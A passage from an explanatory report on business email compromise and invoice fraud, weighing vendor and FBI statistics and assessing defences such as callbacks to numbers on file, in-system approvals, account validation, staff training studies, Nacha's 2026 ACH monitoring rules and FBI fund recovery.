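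Two other sources are more recent but further from the subject. The Anti-Phishing Working Group's *Phishing Activity Trends Report* (2026) counts phishing of all kinds, including the email campaigns that people report to the group. The cybersecurity company Fortra (2026) publishes monthly findings from hundreds of direct engagements between its researchers and BEC criminals.

| Source | What it counts | Periods compared | Change |
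|---|---|---|---|
| Trustmi | Attempts it observed | First half of 2025 and of 2026 | Up 402% |
| FBI | BEC complaints | 2024 and 2025 | Up 16% |
| FBI | Reported BEC losses | 2024 and 2025 | Up 10%, from $2.77 billion to $3.05 billion |
| Association for Financial Professionals | Organisations that experienced BEC | 2024 and 2025 | Up from 63% to 74% |
| APWG | Reported phishing email campaigns | Third quarter of 2025 and second quarter of 2026 | Up 3% |
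| Fortra | BEC attacks it observed | June and July 2026 | Down 12% |

None of the other figures is close to 402%, but they don't refute Trustmi's, mainly because the FBI and AFP data stop at the end of 2025. They overlap with Trustmi's comparison only in the first half of 2025, when Trustmi's count was still low. If payment fraud surged in January 2026, neither dataset would include it yet.

Attempts could also rise steeply while complaints and losses barely change, if most of the additional attempts fail. A clerk at the food wholesaler who spots a fake invoice will probably delete it without reporting it to the FBI. The FBI's figures show that the average BEC loss per complaint fell slightly in 2025, from about $129,000 to $123,000.

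Another weakness of complaints is that few victims make them. The Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre's *Fraud Trends* (2026), which covers the first half of 2026, estimates that only 5% to 10% of fraud is reported. That estimate covers all types of fraud in Canada, so it may not fit American companies. But if they reported as little as 5% of fraud in 2024, an increase to 5.8% would produce the FBI's entire 16% rise without any additional crime.

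The AFP survey avoids this problem because organisations answer it directly, but it counts an organisation that experienced BEC once the same as one that experienced it every day. Starting from 63%, the figure could rise to at most about 1.6 times that level, whatever happened to the number of attempts.

If attempts fell at random on similar organisations, an increase in the share affected from 63% to 74% would mean that the average number of attempts per organisation rose by roughly a third, from about 1 to about 1.35. A fivefold rise would have left more than 99% of organisations affected. The estimate of a third is only a rough illustration, because large companies attract more attempts and some respondents won't notice any. Still, it suggests that attempts may have grown faster in 2025 than the FBI's 16%, though much less than fivefold.

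APWG's figures are the closest in time to Trustmi's, and the trend in them depends heavily on the starting point. People reported 81,710 phishing email campaigns in the third quarter of 2025, 35,583 in the first quarter of 2026 and 83,951 in the second. The last figure is 136% higher than the previous quarter's but only about 3% higher than that of the third quarter of 2025. APWG also warns that email systems sometimes block people from forwarding phishing messages to it, so some of the change may come from reporting rather than phishing. Trustmi compares only two points, and nobody outside the company can check whether early 2025 was unusually quiet.

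The 12% fall Fortra reported shouldn't reassure anyone, because July is outside Trustmi's period and monthly figures fluctuate. Gift cards also made up 50.2% of the payment methods that criminals requested in the cases Fortra dealt with in July. A fake boss who asks an assistant to buy Apple gift cards is committing BEC, but this has little to do with invoices or accounts payable. A fall in gift card scams could easily hide a rise in faked invoices.

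### Which claims hold up

Trustmi's figures support the claim that it observed about five times as many payment fraud attempts as a year earlier, but they don't establish that the average company faced a fivefold increase. The real increase was probably smaller, because Trustmi was growing quickly and adding new tools.

Some increase in BEC is well supported, since the FBI and the AFP used different methods and both found more of it in 2025 than in 2024. There is much less evidence about the first half of 2026, and none of the measures above separates faked approvals or false deadlines from other BEC. The claim that Deadline Deception is spreading therefore depends on Trustmi alone.

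According to SecurityInfoWatch, Trustmi's analysis also found that attackers are "moving away from isolated phishing messages and malware" and towards coordinated campaigns. A count of payment frauds can't support this broader claim, because it doesn't include the attacks that criminals are supposedly giving up. Phishing in general doesn't seem to be declining. APWG recorded 425,808 phishing attacks in June 2026, the most in any month since April 2023, when it recorded 597,789. Coordinated payment fraud may be growing alongside ordinary phishing instead of replacing it.

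Trustmi could settle most of this with data it probably has. It could count only the attempts against companies that were customers throughout both periods, which would remove the effect of new customers. It could also run its current software and definitions over those companies' emails from early 2025 to see how many attempts it missed or classified differently at the time. A ratio still near five would be strong evidence of a real surge, at least among the large companies that buy Trustmi's product.

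## Which checks stop these frauds

According to SecurityInfoWatch, Trustmi advises companies facing Ghost Executive and Deadline Deception to independently verify financial documents and apparent executive approvals rather than accept them as proof that a payment is legitimate. Trustmi also advises that finance and security teams share responsibility for payment fraud, using the same procedures for escalating suspicious requests and the same measures of risk.

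At the food wholesaler, the clerk would no longer treat an email in which the director accepts the $48,000 bill as proof of the director's approval, and would use it only to identify whom to ask.

The advice about teams addresses poor communication between finance and security. A clerk may delete a suspicious invoice without reporting it, while the security team finds the same email in ten other mailboxes and never learns that another employee has already scheduled the invoice for payment. Albany CEO reports that 34.4% of the finance and security leaders in Trustmi's 2025 survey said gaps between the two teams contributed to a recent fraud or near miss. Microsoft's recommendations after the August campaign reflect the same divide, since they all concern email and security software and none covers how a company approves payments.

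Smarttech247 trusts ordinary procedure much more than Trustmi does. It writes that these attacks are "defeated by process, not by technology heroics", and that simple checks stop the overwhelming majority if staff apply them consistently, but it gives no figures. Trustmi sells software that compares data across the payment process, so it has an interest in the opposite view. Smarttech247 also sells security services, so its support for checks as simple as phone calls is slightly more persuasive.

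The nearest thing to evidence comes from AFP (2026), which surveyed 465 US treasury staff in January and asked how well their organisations' controls worked against business email compromise:

| Control | Organisations that use it | Users who rate it "very effective" |
|---|---|---|
| Phoning the payee on a number from official records | 94% | 63% |
| Policy for verifying changes to invoices, bank details and contacts | 96% | 58% |
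| Ban on starting payments from an email | 91% | 53% |
| Senior sign-off above a set amount | 94% | 52% |
| Passcode known only to the two parties | 42% | 52% |
| Training staff to recognise fraudulent emails | 96% | 42% |

These are opinions from people who often run the controls themselves, and AFP didn't compare losses at companies with and without each control. AFP also writes that 20 of every 100 attempts succeed, but the published highlights don't explain where the figure comes from.

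Two versions of the $48,000 invoice show where each control works. In the first, the contractor is invented, the director's approval appears in a fabricated thread, and the bill is supposedly overdue, so the attack fits both of Trustmi's patterns. In the second, the contractor, the repair and the approval are real, but a criminal has changed the account number. This fits neither pattern, but the wholesaler still has to stop it.

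### Phoning a number on file

Out-of-band verification means confirming a request through a separate channel already known to be genuine. If the contractor is invented, a call to the director on the number in the company directory reveals that the approval was forged, and staff can ignore the deadline.

Phoning the contractor would be useless here because the number on file came from the fraudster's paperwork. If only the account number is false, the clerk should instead phone the contractor on a number the wholesaler has used before. The clerk therefore has to work out which fact is in doubt before deciding whom to call.

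Companies also make verification calls incorrectly. At one organisation in a survey by the Association for Financial Professionals (AFP), someone posing as a client emailed new bank details, and accounts payable staff confirmed them by calling the number in the email. The company avoided a loss by luck. Its system failed to save the new details, so the first payment went to the right account. When the fraudster demanded payment again, the company sent a wire, but it was returned because the fraudster's account couldn't accept wires. AFP describes other incidents in which staff skipped the callback or asked for confirmation by email, sometimes in the same thread as the original request.

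An incoming call doesn't count as verification. One fraudster in the survey posed as a company's bank and used the bank's real phone number, but the company contacted the bank independently and discovered the fraud. Another used a deepfake video call to pose as a chief financial officer and request an urgent payment over WhatsApp. A "stop, think and ask" policy requiring further checks prevented the payment. The safest response to such a call is to hang up and dial the number on file.

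In Deadline Deception, the fraudster tries to get around this control by persuading the clerk that there is no time to call. If a rule requires a call for every new supplier and every changed account, the clerk doesn't have to decide whether to make one, and doesn't have to tell the director that something looks wrong. AFP recommends standard turnaround times for payments and a closer look at emergency ones. If the wholesaler never pays a new supplier within three working days, a demand for payment today will fail, though an honest contractor will occasionally have to wait.

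The number of manual callbacks depends on how many suppliers are new or have changed their details, not on how many emails fraudsters send. If the wholesaler had 40 such cases in three months and each call took ten minutes, they would take less than seven hours in total. Baptiste Collot, whose company sells bank account validation, still argues in Trustpair's *AI Fraud Outpaces Human Defenses* that manual callbacks cannot defend against attacks generated at scale.

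Smarttech247 also suggests agreeing on a private phrase for urgent requests. This could expose a cloned voice, but it stops working once somebody types the phrase into an email that a criminal can read.

### Approvals and second signatures

A company can also refuse to accept approvals by email. The director would have to log in to the payment system to approve the $48,000, and the clerk would ignore any emailed approval, genuine or forged. In a Ghost Executive attack, the invoice would then stay in the queue unapproved, however convincing the fabricated thread was.

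The director can still approve a fraudulent payment by mistake, for example when a notification arrives between meetings and the director vaguely remembers some trouble with the freezers. A criminal with the director's password could also approve the payment. And the director usually considers whether the work was worth the money rather than whether the account number is right. One of AFP's respondents described a scammer who took over an important vendor's mailbox and sent false invoices, which the company processed "in the normal way with all approval steps".

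Requiring a second person to release a payment adds protection only if that person checks it independently. Suppose two employees each miss one fraud in five. If they check independently, the company pays one fraud in 25, but if the second employee trusts the first, the company still pays one in five. In a batch of two hundred payments, the second employee is more likely to trust the first than to check independently.

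Mendahun recommends dividing payment duties between employees. The wholesaler could require one employee to enter a supplier's bank details and another to release money to that supplier. It could also give the second employee a separate list of new suppliers and changed accounts, with a note of who made each call. That list would flag both versions of the $48,000 invoice.

The order of the steps also matters. In the hijacked vendor mailbox case, someone entered the scammer's new account in the system before the treasury team could confirm it. The system could close that gap by blocking payments to a new account until a second person confirms it.

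### Checking the account and the email

Some bank account validation services compare the account owner's name with the supplier's, as well as confirming that the account exists. A name check could catch the changed account number, unless the criminal had opened an account in a similar name. It works less well against an invented contractor, because a fraudster can open an account in the name on the invoice. It also doesn't verify the approval or the deadline.

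Many companies validate suppliers' bank accounts too rarely. Trustpair commissioned a survey of 250 senior finance executives at US companies with revenue of at least $500 million. Only 32% of the companies validated accounts continuously or in real time, and 13% had no validation process. A company that validates an account only when the supplier joins won't notice if a criminal changes the details later.

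Email authentication is a narrower check that, when properly configured, makes it hard for a fraudster to put the director's exact address in the sender line. A company publishes records that show which servers may send email from its domain, and the recipient's email system checks messages against them. But anyone who registers a lookalike domain can publish valid records for it. A message from someone else's domain can pass too, and the fake ServiceNow invoice that IRONSCALES examined did.

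Microsoft also recommends a feature that removes messages after delivery if it later identifies them as malicious. Paying slowly helps here too, because Microsoft may identify the email before Thursday's payment run. But removing the email doesn't remove the invoice if the clerk has already entered it in the accounting system. Somebody in security has to tell finance, which is why Trustmi's advice about shared escalation is useful.

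### Software that compares records

Trustmi's software could flag both versions of the $48,000 invoice, because the invented contractor has no history with the wholesaler and the changed account number doesn't match earlier payments. It would do so even if the clerk was in a hurry or afraid to question the boss. Sublime Security uses a similar method on email alone, and says its software detected the August attack partly from the fabricated approvals and mismatched domains.

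Software can flag a payment as suspicious, but it can't confirm that the director approved it, so somebody still has to phone to check. It also raises false alarms, since an honest new contractor looks much like an invented one. Roughly one payment in every 20,000 is a fraud attempt, judging by Trustmi's own figures. Even if its software caught every attempt and wrongly flagged only one genuine payment in 1,000, staff would face about 20 false alarms for each fraud attempt.

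AFP's *Over 75% of US Firms Experienced Payments Fraud in 2025* (2026) found that only 17% of organisations reported using AI against payment fraud. Of those, 49% said it made fraud reporting more efficient and 43% said it helped to identify fraud in real time. These figures don't show whether the companies lost less money to fraud.

Smarttech247 has the better argument for the two patterns Trustmi named. A call to the director exposes a forged approval, and a fixed waiting period makes a false deadline much less effective. Software is more useful in a large company that can't be sure everyone makes the calls, and for catching changed account numbers, which the director won't notice. A company that lets staff skip callbacks should probably fix that before buying software.

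### Whether training helps

Trustmi surveyed 1,000 US employees in June 2026 who worked with invoices, payment approvals or similar tasks. While 78% were confident they could identify a fraudulent payment request, 81% said they would probably assume a request was legitimate if it appeared in an existing email thread. Thread hijacking and fabricated threads both exploit that assumption.

Employees may be overconfident, as Trustmi concludes, but its survey collected opinions and didn't test whether anyone could spot a fraud. Trustmi also overstates some of the results. It writes in its subheading that 84% of employees expect AI-generated impersonation to "slip past them", but they agreed only that AI would make workplace fraud harder to detect.

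Trustmi also reports that 70% of respondents ranked typos, fonts or grammatical errors as their top warning sign, and *Trustmi survey finds confidence gap in payment fraud* (Tarre, 2026) repeats this. But 25% chose an unfamiliar sender, 22% unusual urgency and 16% a suspicious invoice. These add up to 133%, so respondents could evidently choose more than one answer, and the share who put typos first may be well below 70%.

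In the same survey, 61% of employees said their employer rarely or never provided fraud training, while 96% of the organisations in AFP's survey said they trained staff to recognise fraudulent emails. The two surveys covered different people, and an employee may count an annual course as "rarely". Many companies may also provide training that their staff barely notice.

The best independent trial supports that explanation. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) followed more than 19,500 employees of a large healthcare organisation through eight months of simulated phishing. They randomly assigned each employee to one of four kinds of training or to a control group. Employees who clicked a link saw a training page, or an ordinary error message if they were in the control group.

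Training lowered the average failure rate by 1.7 percentage points, which is 17 fewer clicks per 1,000 emails. The choice of email mattered far more. In the control group, 1.6% of recipients fell for a message about an Outlook password and 31.0% for one about a change in holiday policy. More than half of the training sessions lasted under ten seconds. Employees who completed an interactive session were 19% less likely to fail later, but people who finish the training may already be more careful.

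*Phishing in Organizations* (2021), an earlier randomised trial at a large company, found no benefit from voluntary training offered after a click. In the trained half, 801 people fell for two or more emails, compared with 647 in the untrained half. The researchers suggest training may have made some people more vulnerable, perhaps because it left them overconfident in the company's protection. They didn't test compulsory training.

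The content of the training page may matter. Hydari and colleagues analysed records of 19,341 university employees who received simulated phishing between 2016 and 2020. People who clicked on one email were more likely to click on the next, mostly because some people are more prone to clicking. After allowing for that, the researchers estimated that clicking and then being shown a training page still raised the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. This effect largely disappeared when the page urged people to report suspicious emails. The university hadn't assigned the pages at random, so this evidence is weaker than that from the trials.

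These studies all measured clicks rather than payments, but they still suggest that a company shouldn't count on a clerk to recognise a good forgery. Teaching the clerk when to phone, which number to use and where to report a suspicion would be more sensible. Alert employees do catch some frauds, though. In one of AFP's cases, somebody questioned an invoice that named a former employee and an old company location, which uncovered a broader fraud attempt.

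### The ACH rules of June 2026

Nacha now requires businesses that pay by ACH to look for this kind of fraud. The requirement took effect on 20 March 2026 for every bank that sends ACH payments for its customers, and for businesses and payment processors that had handled at least 6 million such payments in 2023. Nacha removed the threshold on 19 June, a public holiday, so in practice the requirement reached the remaining businesses and processors on Monday 22 June.

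The wholesaler must now have procedures "reasonably intended to identify" payments that may be unauthorised or obtained under false pretenses. It must review these procedures at least once a year. It can concentrate on riskier payments and exempt those with very low risk, but it can't decide that no monitoring is necessary. Nacha gives controls on changes to suppliers' and employees' payment details as an example of a suitable procedure.

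Nacha's rules don't prescribe a method or require anyone to monitor payments before the bank processes them, although Nacha acknowledges that early monitoring offers the best chance of preventing fraud. The rules also don't oblige companies to prevent the fraud, and they don't change who bears the loss. Trustpair's claim that Nacha's March requirements would "mandate upfront account validation" is therefore wrong.

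Nacha's definition of false pretenses may not cover every invented supplier. Posing as the director to approve the $48,000 should count, but Nacha excludes scams involving fake or non-existent goods and services. It isn't clear whether the definition covers an invented contractor who bills for a repair that never happened but doesn't forge an approval.

The larger change may be at the receiving bank. When the first phase began, Nacha (2026) quoted Devon Marsh, one of its managing directors, as saying that receiving banks had a role for the first time. The receiving bank can see how old the fraudster's account is and what usually goes into it, which the wholesaler can't. Nacha's warning signs include a corporate payment into a consumer account, like the one on the fake ServiceNow invoice that Eaton examined. A bank that suspects fraud can delay access to the money while it investigates, or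 send the money back.

It is too early to judge the rules. Trustmi's figures end on 30 June, barely a week after the second phase began.

### Getting the money back

The FBI advises a company that discovers a fraudulent transfer to contact its bank immediately and ask for a recall. The company should then file a complaint with the Internet Crime Complaint Center, whatever the amount, and include the full transaction details. The center's Recovery Asset Team can ask the receiving bank to freeze the money, and can ask other banks to do the same if the fraudster has already moved it.

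In 2025 the team used this process in 3,900 cases of attempted theft, worth about $1.16 billion, and banks froze $679 million. The 58% success rate is the share of the money frozen, not the share of cases. It covers several kinds of fraud, and the frozen money has not necessarily been returned. The rate also doesn't show a typical victim's chances, because the team acted on only a small fraction of the complaints the center received, and the average case involved almost $300,000.

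Speed matters because fraudsters empty the accounts. In March 2025 a home buyer in Missouri sent more than $1.3 million to a fraudulent account after receiving false instructions by email. The account's owner, also a scam victim, had been told to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. The team got the account frozen. A month later a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account, and the receiving bank, which already knew about the first fraud, alerted the sending bank in time to recall the wire.

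Many companies recover much less. Of the organisations in AFP's survey that experienced payment fraud, 30% recovered more than three-quarters of what they lost and 20% recovered nothing. One company made three payments totalling $150,000 to a fraudster who seemed to be a trusted vendor, discovered the fraud later and got back $915.

An invented supplier could delay discovery, because no real contractor will complain about an unpaid bill. The wholesaler may not notice the fraud until the director wonders why the repair budget is $48,000 short. A daily message to each director, listing the payments made on their approval, could help them catch it the same afternoon.
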